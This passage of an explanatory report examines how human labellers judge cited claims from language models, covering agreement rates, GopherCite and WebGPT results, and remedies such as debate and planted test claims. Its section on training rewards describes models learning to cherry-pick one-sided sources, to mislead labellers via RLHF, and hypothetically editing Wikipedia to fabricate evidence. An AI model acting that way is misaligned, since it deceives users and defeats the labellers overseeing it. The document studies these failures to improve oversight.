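Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of the claims by hand. They agreed on 78% of them when judging the web results and 82% when judging passages from Wikipedia. Both worked from the same evidence, so their disagreements came from how each person read it.

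These components can be combined in a simple formula. Let f be the share of claims on which a change of evidence would change a labeller's verdict, and let d be the share on which two labellers with the same evidence disagree. If the label is two-way and the two kinds of disagreement are independent, labellers who search separately will agree on a share

(1 − f)(1 − d) + fd

of the claims. The last term is there because the two differences sometimes cancel out. A labeller can find a different page, read it differently, and end up with the same label as a colleague.

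If f = 25% and d = 22%, labellers who search separately would agree 64% of the time. Giving them the same source reduces f to zero and raises agreement to 78%. Agreement would rise further only if they also started to read the source in the same way. This estimate probably overstates the benefit of supplying a source, because a set of web results differs more from a single Wikipedia article than two people's web searches would differ from each other. If f were 10%, agreement would rise only from 72% to 78%.

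#### When labellers see the original passage

The relabelling check by Niwa and colleagues shows that labellers can agree closely when they have to find almost no evidence themselves. In the original labelling, three people were given the same list of up to ten web pages for each claim. They read the pages in order, stopped when they could decide, and recorded the passage that settled it. The two recheckers read only the passage behind the original judgement, and their labels matched each other and the original on 94% of the 50 claims.

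Even with a shared list, the original labellers still had to look for the evidence. They had about nine pages per claim, and only 7% of all the pages ended up as evidence. Niwa and colleagues don't report how often the three labellers agreed at this stage, so we can't tell how much the single passage helped.

The reported 98% is the share of factuality labels that a fixed rule settled without discussion, not the rate at which labellers agreed. Under the rule, a label of "supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information", even if two of the three labellers chose the latter. This makes sense if one labeller found a page that the others missed, but it produces the wrong label if all three saw the page and one misread it.

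The 94% also comes from only 50 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Someone had already judged that each passage settled its claim, so these passages were probably clearer than an average citation. The guidelines told labellers not to record any evidence for claims they marked "not enough information" or "unevaluable", which make up 38% of the dataset, so it is unclear what the relabellers saw for those claims.

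Amatya and colleagues' labellers had a harder task with web evidence. They saw up to ten search results per claim, which no person had selected, and had to decide whether anything in them backed every part of the claim. One labeller could miss a sentence that the other noticed, which may explain some of the gap between their 78% agreement and the 94% in the relabelling check. A citation to a passage removes more of the disagreement about evidence than a citation to a page or a list.

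Language models showed a similar pattern when Niwa and colleagues tested six of them on the same dataset, using a score between 0 and 1 that gives each label equal weight. The scores were within 0.08 of one another when the models received only the claim and the deciding passage. When the models had to pick out the relevant source from up to ten pages, the range widened to 0.25. This suggests that the models differed more in finding the evidence than in reading it, although the scores don't measure how often the models agreed with one another.

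#### Claims without a citation of their own

Labellers can also disagree about which source belongs to a claim. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEER*, a benchmark for AI-written research reports, that reports don't repeat a citation for every sentence that depends on it. In their example, one sentence says that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories, and cites a source. The next sentence says that this is due to layering different semiconductor materials, but has no citation.

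One labeller might check the second sentence against the source cited in the first, while another might mark it as having no source. They would then disagree even though they had the same citations. The later claim that more efficient cells will reduce the land needed for solar farms has the same problem, with the citation a paragraph further away.

Han and colleagues use a language model to trace each sentence back to the earlier ones it depends on, and treat the citations in those earlier sentences as possible evidence. They count a sentence as supported only if at least one of the cited sources backs it. A project with human labellers could do this tracing before labelling begins and show everyone the same result. That would remove disagreement about which sources apply to a sentence, but a mistake in the tracing would mislead every labeller.

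### Five labellers and one source

Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose five labellers search independently and each is right about 70% of claims. Any two of them agree 58% of the time, and all five agree on 17% of claims. But the majority is right 84% of the time, because the others outvote the one or two who are wrong.

Now suppose that all five instead follow the same source without misreading it, and that the source is right 80% of the time. They will agree on every claim. Each person is more accurate than before, but the majority is only 80% accurate, because whenever the source is wrong, all five are wrong.

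| Labellers per claim | Accuracy of the majority: independent searches | Accuracy of the majority: one shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

The shared source is better with one or three labellers and worse with five or more. A project that judged the two methods by agreement would always choose the shared source, because it produces 100% agreement rather than 58%.

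The example overstates the benefit of independent searches, because real labellers type similar words into the same search engine and often open the same result. Suppose that on some claims all five land on one page, which is right 70% of the time, and that they search independently on the rest. If they share a page on more than about 27% of claims, the majority's accuracy falls below 80% and the shared source is again more accurate. In Resnick and colleagues' experiment, the people who searched for themselves evidently did so independently enough for large panels to benefit.

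A project that already has several good sources for a claim could also divide them among its labellers with little extra work. If each of the five labellers followed a different source, and each source was independently right 80% of the time, the majority would be right on 94% of claims. The real figure would be lower because sources copy from one another.

Resnick and colleagues suspect that the best procedure would combine the two approaches, with each person searching and also looking at links found by others, especially by people with different politics. The order probably matters, because labellers who saw the shared links first might not search very hard, and their judgments would lose much of their independence. A project could ask for a provisional label after the search and a final one after the links. Comparing the two would also show how often the links changed people's minds.

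### Comparing agreement between studies

If support labels are easier to agree about than factuality labels, studies of support might be expected to report higher agreement. The table below collects figures from projects described so far. Some of them report how often three people all agreed, which is lower than the rate for two people, so the fourth column converts these to the average for a pair. (The figure for NewsBench is the earlier estimate from its alpha.)

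| Study | Label | Evidence | Average agreement between two labellers | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues, web | Support | Up to ten search results | 78% | Kappa 0.50 |
| Amatya and colleagues, Wikipedia | Support | Up to ten passages from one article | 82% | Kappa 0.64 |
| Song and colleagues | Support | A list of search results | 87% | Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| Niwa and colleagues, relabelling check | Support, in effect | The original passage | At most 96% | Not reported |
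| Thorne and colleagues | Support | A section of a Wikipedia article | Not reported | Fleiss' kappa 0.36 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Factuality | A short reference answer, then own search | 90% | Kappa 0.81 |
| Wilde and colleagues, NewsBench | Factuality | Own search | About 80% | Alpha 0.39 |

Agreement is not clearly higher for either support or factuality labels. The chance-corrected values range from 0.36 to 0.73 for support and from 0.39 to 0.81 for factuality. They vary far more within each kind of label than between the two, and most of that variation probably comes from other differences between the studies.

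The projects' claims differed in difficulty. Valjakka and colleagues' labellers checked answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and could see the correct answer. NewsBench used claims about politics, and Thorne and colleagues used claims from real search queries, many of which left out the place or time. If the projects had exchanged claims, the ranking of their agreement figures would probably have reversed.

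The mix of labels also affects alpha. Amatya and colleagues chose a sample in which the automatic checker had accepted about half of the claims and rejected the rest. False claims were much rarer in NewsBench, which lowers its alpha.

The number of options also affects agreement. Amatya and colleagues let labellers answer "cannot tell from evidence" but counted that answer as "not supported" when measuring agreement, so two people who chose different options for the same claim could count as agreeing. Song and colleagues kept "inconclusive" as a separate label, and would have reported slightly higher raw agreement if they had merged it with "contradicted".

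Finally, the labellers differed in background and in how much help they had. The two people in Amatya and colleagues' audit had co-written the paper and knew its rules well. One of them also revised some labels after a check found blanks and answers that broke the rules, which may have raised their agreement. NewsBench's specialists had to decide for themselves how long to search.

Even the two rows from Amatya and colleagues are hard to compare, although the same two people labelled the claims. The Wikipedia figure covers only biographies, while the web figure also includes claims from general questions. The gap between 78% and 82% could also be due to chance, since one figure is based on 261 claims and the other on 173.

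A fair test would give comparable labellers the same claims. Some would search for evidence themselves and others would receive a source. Within each group, some would judge whether the claim is true and others whether the evidence supports it. Comparing agreement across the groups would separate the effect of sharing evidence from the effect of asking a narrower question, two changes that WebGPT's design combines.

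The test would also need claims already known to be true or false, including some false ones with convincing sources. Otherwise, a method that led every labeller to the same mistake would get a perfect score, because the test would measure only agreement.

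## When citations mislead the labeller

A citation can lead a labeller to the wrong factuality label in three ways. The source may be wrong, as an out-of-date hospital page on metformin might be. The source may be accurate but unrepresentative, as when the model cites one trial that supports its claim and omits two that don't. Or the source may not support the claim, and the labeller accepts the claim anyway because it has a citation.

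More careful reading helps only when the labeller has skipped the check.

### False answers that a source supports

Menick and colleagues at DeepMind found a large gap between support and truth when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions. When people saw each answer with its quotation, they marked 59.3% of the answers as both supported and plausible. When people saw the same answers without quotations, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they marked only 22.4% as true.

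Even if every true answer was supported and plausible, at least 36.9% of all the answers were supported and plausible but untrue. That is 62% of the answers that passed the support test, whereas the earlier worked example assumed 5% of supported claims were false. The figure would be much lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA uses questions that some people get wrong.

When asked "what does drinking red bull give you?", GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Labellers marked both answers as supported. Their comments suggest they knew such claims were untrue, although their instructions were to reject any answer they knew to be false. Menick and colleagues say the training data hadn't covered metaphor,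 satire and fiction. A paragraph about these in the guidelines would probably have prevented many of these errors.

Some true answers have no source to quote, and this problem is harder to fix. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, for example. But GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use 10%. Requiring a source therefore favours claims that someone has written down, and popular errors that no one has corrected can pass more easily than the truth.

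GopherCite gave true answers less often than the model it was built from, which answered without citations and was truthful 31.0% of the time. GopherCite was more informative, and the share of answers that were both true and informative was about the same (22.2% with citations and 21.2% without).

WebGPT did much better on TruthfulQA. Nakano and colleagues report that 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which beat every version of GPT-3 they tested. They credit the search engine's filtering and their instruction to prefer reliable sources, whereas GopherCite's developers passed pages to the model regardless of source. The two projects used different models and evaluation procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that rating sources helps. Even so, WebGPT still gave some false answers, such as "you can make a wish come true by the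 power of thought" when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success.

*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) presents a method for making models cite more accurately, but cautions against equating better citations with better factuality. A model can correctly cite a passage that is false, or that is misleading without its context.

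### How training rewards one-sided sources

Suppose a user asks, "Why does remote work lower productivity?" A model trained with citations could go wrong as follows.

1. The model searches and finds both the Indian trial, in which home workers produced less, and the Ctrip trial, in which they produced more.
2. It answers that remote work lowers productivity and cites only the Indian trial.
3. The labeller sees the answer and the Indian trial, finds that they match, and approves the answer.
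4. The reward model learns to give high scores to answers like this one, and training makes the model produce more of them.

If another user asked why remote work *raises* productivity, the model could cite only the Ctrip trial, and the labellers could approve that answer too. They would then have approved two contradictory answers, even though they read the cited sources correctly.

Selection can favour misleading citations even without any intent to deceive. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of pairing a particular false claim with a source that labellers would find convincing, the chance that at least one of the 64 does so is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A well-sourced true answer may still score higher, so selection does the most harm when the evidence for the truth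 is dull, technical or hard to quote.

Nakano and colleagues warned that their own procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly reflect the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions.

They also saw what they called early signs of it. WebGPT usually answered as if the assumptions built into a question were true, and the question's stance seemed to influence its answers. They examined *reference-point bias* too, the tendency to answer from the viewpoint of one country or culture when the question doesn't specify one. If a user asks when the school year starts and the model answers for America, an American page will support the answer, and an American labeller may not notice that it leaves out other countries.

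These signs don't prove that rewarding citations caused the bias. Nakano and colleagues note that WebGPT also inherited biases from GPT-3, which affected what it searched for and what it included. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides more direct evidence that training can have this effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate.

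In the most extreme case, a model would create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues give the example of a model that edits Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and say that training would probably reinforce this if the model ever happened to do it. WebGPT had no direct way to do this because it could only send search queries and follow links, but an agent that can fill in forms might be able to.

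### Accepting a citation without checking it

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment run in early 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. One group of 814 saw only the text, and another group of 785 saw the same text with clickable links to sources.

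The links raised the average rating by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. The effect is statistically significant but small, about 0.08 standard deviations. People who were shown links also spent about six seconds longer on each answer, which is too short for most of them to have read the sources.

To test whether link quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Ratings fell by only 0.021, which could easily be due to chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when invalid.

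The evidence for that is stronger for broken links than for irrelevant ones. Irrelevant links appeared on only two topics, and the margin of error for them is about 0.13 points either way, which is larger than the effect of adding links. The researchers also changed just one link per answer, so the result doesn't show that people would trust an answer if all its citations were bad.

The most telling case was an accident. Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation included policies for fighting *deflation*, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The title alone should have made readers suspicious. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which the links significantly raised trust. (With nine topics, one such result could be a fluke.)

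In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some people who saw citations, these were web pages found by searching for the answer, while for others they were random pages taken from other people's questions.

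People rated answers with citations higher than answers without them, but rated answers with five citations no higher than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones, so at least some of them noticed the difference. But participants moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%).

According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the paper gives little direct evidence for this. The only direct comparison it describes between random citations and no citations is limited to cases where people had looked at the random citation. Those answers scored 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citation, and the difference was not significant. People who are already suspicious are more likely to look, so this comparison doesn't show how random citations affect people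 who don't look. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although they came from 303 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Both experiments measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. *HoT* (2025) tested that ability, but with highlighted text instead of citations to outside sources. Highlights marked the facts in a question and the places where the model used them in its answer, so a reader could match the two. In the experiment, 63 students each judged ten of the model's worked answers to arithmetic and reading problems, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each student saw either highlighted answers or the same answers without highlights.

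| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers correctly accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers correctly rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The students were faster with highlights but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28%. Their individual scores varied widely, so the improvement on right answers could be due to chance, though the decline on wrong answers probably isn't.

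Taking these rates at face value, highlights raise overall accuracy when the model is right on more than about 75% of questions. *HoT* reasonably points out that models usually are. But in a labelling project, the errors often matter most. If the model is right 90% of the time, 3.8% of the answers students accepted without highlights would be wrong, compared with 5.6% with highlights. Labellers using highlights would be more accurate overall but would miss more of the mistakes the project was paying them to find.

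Si and colleagues saw a similar pattern with written explanations. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones, which suggests they weren't examining the wrong explanations more closely.

Warnings can lower trust without making people check more. Li and Aral showed another group answers with coloured highlights on passages that other web content supported or contradicted. The highlights lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than links had raised it, but people spent five seconds less on each answer.

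Most of the people in these experiments were ordinary users, not trained labellers. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, asked them how much they trusted an answer without telling them to check its sources. A labeller paid to judge support should open far more than a tenth of the citations. The students in *HoT* are a closer comparison because their task was to find out whether the answer was right, though they were also untrained as labellers. These studies are good evidence that citations and highlights can make people less critical, but they don't show how often this happens in a well-run project. The risk is probably highest when a labeller has just seen fifty good citations in a row.

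### When searching makes people less accurate

Searching for sources, instead of being given them, can also mislead people. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people were more likely to believe false news articles after searching online to evaluate them. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, by contrast, crowd workers who searched agreed more with journalists.

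Both findings can be true because the two teams measured different things. Aslett and colleagues looked at belief in false articles, while Resnick and colleagues compared ratings of all the articles with journalists' ratings. In a hypothetical set of 100 articles, 70 are true, and searching raises belief in the true ones from 60% to 75% and in the false ones from 30% to 36%. People then make more mistakes about false articles, but the share of all articles they judge correctly rises from 63% to about 72%.

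Resnick and colleagues also improved their results by averaging many people's ratings, and they required each worker who searched to supply a link to evidence. People who have to justify a rating may search more carefully than people who are only encouraged to search.

Timing may matter too. Many of the articles in Aslett and colleagues' experiments were only a day or two old, so there was little reliable coverage to find, while Resnick and colleagues' workers searched weeks or months after publication. But timing can't be the full explanation, since Aslett and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with articles that were months old.

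The quality of the search results better explains the effect. Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results some participants saw and found the effect mainly among people whose searches returned unreliable pages. Such pages were more common when people searched for the article's own headline or web address. A labeller who pastes a model's sentence into a search engine could have the same problem, because the results will favour pages that use the same words. It would be better to search for the subject in neutral terms, and then for the opposite of the claim.

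### Four ways to catch misleading citations

A project could show the labeller evidence on both sides, plant claims with known answers, check a sample of claims from scratch, or ask the labeller to find another source.

| Remedy | Main cost | Wrong source | One-sided sources | Unchecked citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second source found by the labeller | One search per claim | Often caught, unless the error is widespread | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught |
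| Evidence for and against | Two cases to prepare and read | Caught if the other side finds a better source | Usually caught | Often caught, if the other side points out the mismatch |
| Independent search on a sample | A full check of each sampled claim | Often caught, in the sample only | Often caught, in the sample only | Often caught, in the sample only |
| Hidden known-answer claims | Writing and labelling the extra claims | Not caught | Not caught | Shows how often it happens |

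These ratings are rough judgements, because no experiment has compared all four.

#### A second source

In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn tried to design a procedure that would almost never pass a false claim, then looked for false claims that would still pass. The first version required one reputable source. Later versions tightened the standard for a reputable source, then required several sources, and finally required the labeller to find another reputable source independently.

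Even the last version failed on the claim "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" (paranormal knowledge of the future). Dunn found apparent support in a reference dictionary, an article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and two books by academics at respected institutions. A labeller who searched for another source would probably have found more apparent support. Dunn suspects this is because believers use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do.

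This was one person's search for failures, so it shows that the procedure can fail but not how often. Dunn also counted a source as supporting the claim whenever someone could reasonably read it that way. A strict labeller might have rejected several of the sources because they don't justify the word "conclusively". Dunn still recommends citing several reliable sources and having labellers find one more, at least for current models. That seems right for the outdated metformin rule, where a search would probably turn up the newer drug label. An extra source is much less useful when the error is common enough to fill the first page of search results.

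The added search also uses up some of the time that citations were meant to save. A project could limit the extra time by requiring the search only when the labeller is about to accept a claim and a mistake would be serious, as with medical advice.

#### Evidence for and against each claim

Nakano and colleagues suggested *debate* as a remedy for cherry-picking. In the original proposal, two copies of a model argue over an answer, one defending it and the other attacking the weakest step, until they reach a point simple enough for a person to judge. A labelling project could use a simpler version in which one model looks for evidence for the claim, another looks for evidence against it, and the labeller sees both. If the first model cited only the Indian trial of remote work, the second model's task would be to find contrary evidence, such as the Ctrip trial.

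According to Dunn, early tests of debate with people had very limited success. More recent results are better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked human judges to answer questions about a story they couldn't read. Debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could support them with exact quotations. The judges were more accurate after hearing two opposing debaters than after hearing one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with language models as debaters.

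The judges' task was close to judging citations, because they saw only passages that somebody had chosen to persuade them. The results are good evidence that an opponent helps against one-sided quotation. They are weaker evidence that an opponent helps when a source is wrong, because the story could not be wrong about its own contents. Debaters quoting web pages could set a bad page against a good one, and the labeller would still have to decide which to trust.

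Showing both sides can also create doubt about claims that deserve none. An opposing model can find a source to cite against almost any well-established fact. For example, it could cite a retracted paper linking vaccines to autism. The figures from Si and colleagues' experiment imply that two-sided explanations give more accurate labels than a single explanation only if the single explanation would be right on fewer than 60% of claims. Most current models would do better than that on ordinary claims, so it makes sense to save two-sided explanations for claims that are contested or that an automatic checker has flagged.

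#### Independent search on a sample

A project could also give a random sample of claims to new labellers to check from scratch, without seeing the model's citations. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for three labellers, checking 200 claims would cost $1,500. If the original labellers had accepted all 200 and the new ones found 10 to be false, plausibly between 2% and 9% of all the claims the original labellers accepted would be false.

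After recording a label, the new labeller could open the original citation and explain what went wrong. This would show whether the project needs better sources, opposing evidence, or more careful labellers. The estimate depends on good searches. A false claim with as much online support as precognition would probably still be labelled true, and technical claims would need a specialist, who would cost much more.

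Checking a small sample of claims is better for measuring the problem than for removing the incentive to mislead. If the project checks 10% of claims, a false claim with a convincing source will go unchecked nine times out of ten. If the model earns one point each time that happens, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed nine points before such claims lost it points on average, even if the check never missed an error.

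#### Hidden known-answer claims

The easiest way to find labellers who don't check citations is to plant some citations that don't support their claims. The project could swap a citation for one on a related subject, or remove a qualification such as "in mice" from a claim. A labeller who accepts one of these either hasn't read the source or hasn't read it carefully enough. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those their specialists checked. Dunn suggests using particularly hard claims of this kind to select labellers, but did not test the idea.

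A few planted claims per person can identify only the worst labellers. If each labeller sees 20 faulty citations, someone who accepts 45% of them would accept nine on average, and someone who accepts 28% would accept between five and six. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. With 30 labellers, however, the project would have 600 results, enough to estimate the group's acceptance rate to within about four percentage points and to tell whether a new display, such as highlighted passages, makes people less careful.

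The planted set should include sound claims too, so that the project can measure how often people wrongly reject them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which people judge answers that an AI system extracted from science news. About 30% of the answers are wrong, and participants see the full article, three relevant passages or an AI-written explanation. The researchers record both how often people accept an answer and how often they judge it correctly, which helps distinguish better judgement from greater trust. But a project that plants errors much more often than they occur naturally may teach its labellers to be too suspicious.

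Planted claims can't test whether labellers notice wrong or one-sided sources if the labellers are only asked to judge support. If the project plants the old metformin rule and cites the old hospital page, "supported" is the correct label. To learn whether labellers would notice that the rule is out of date, the project has to ask them separately whether the claim is true and give them time to check.
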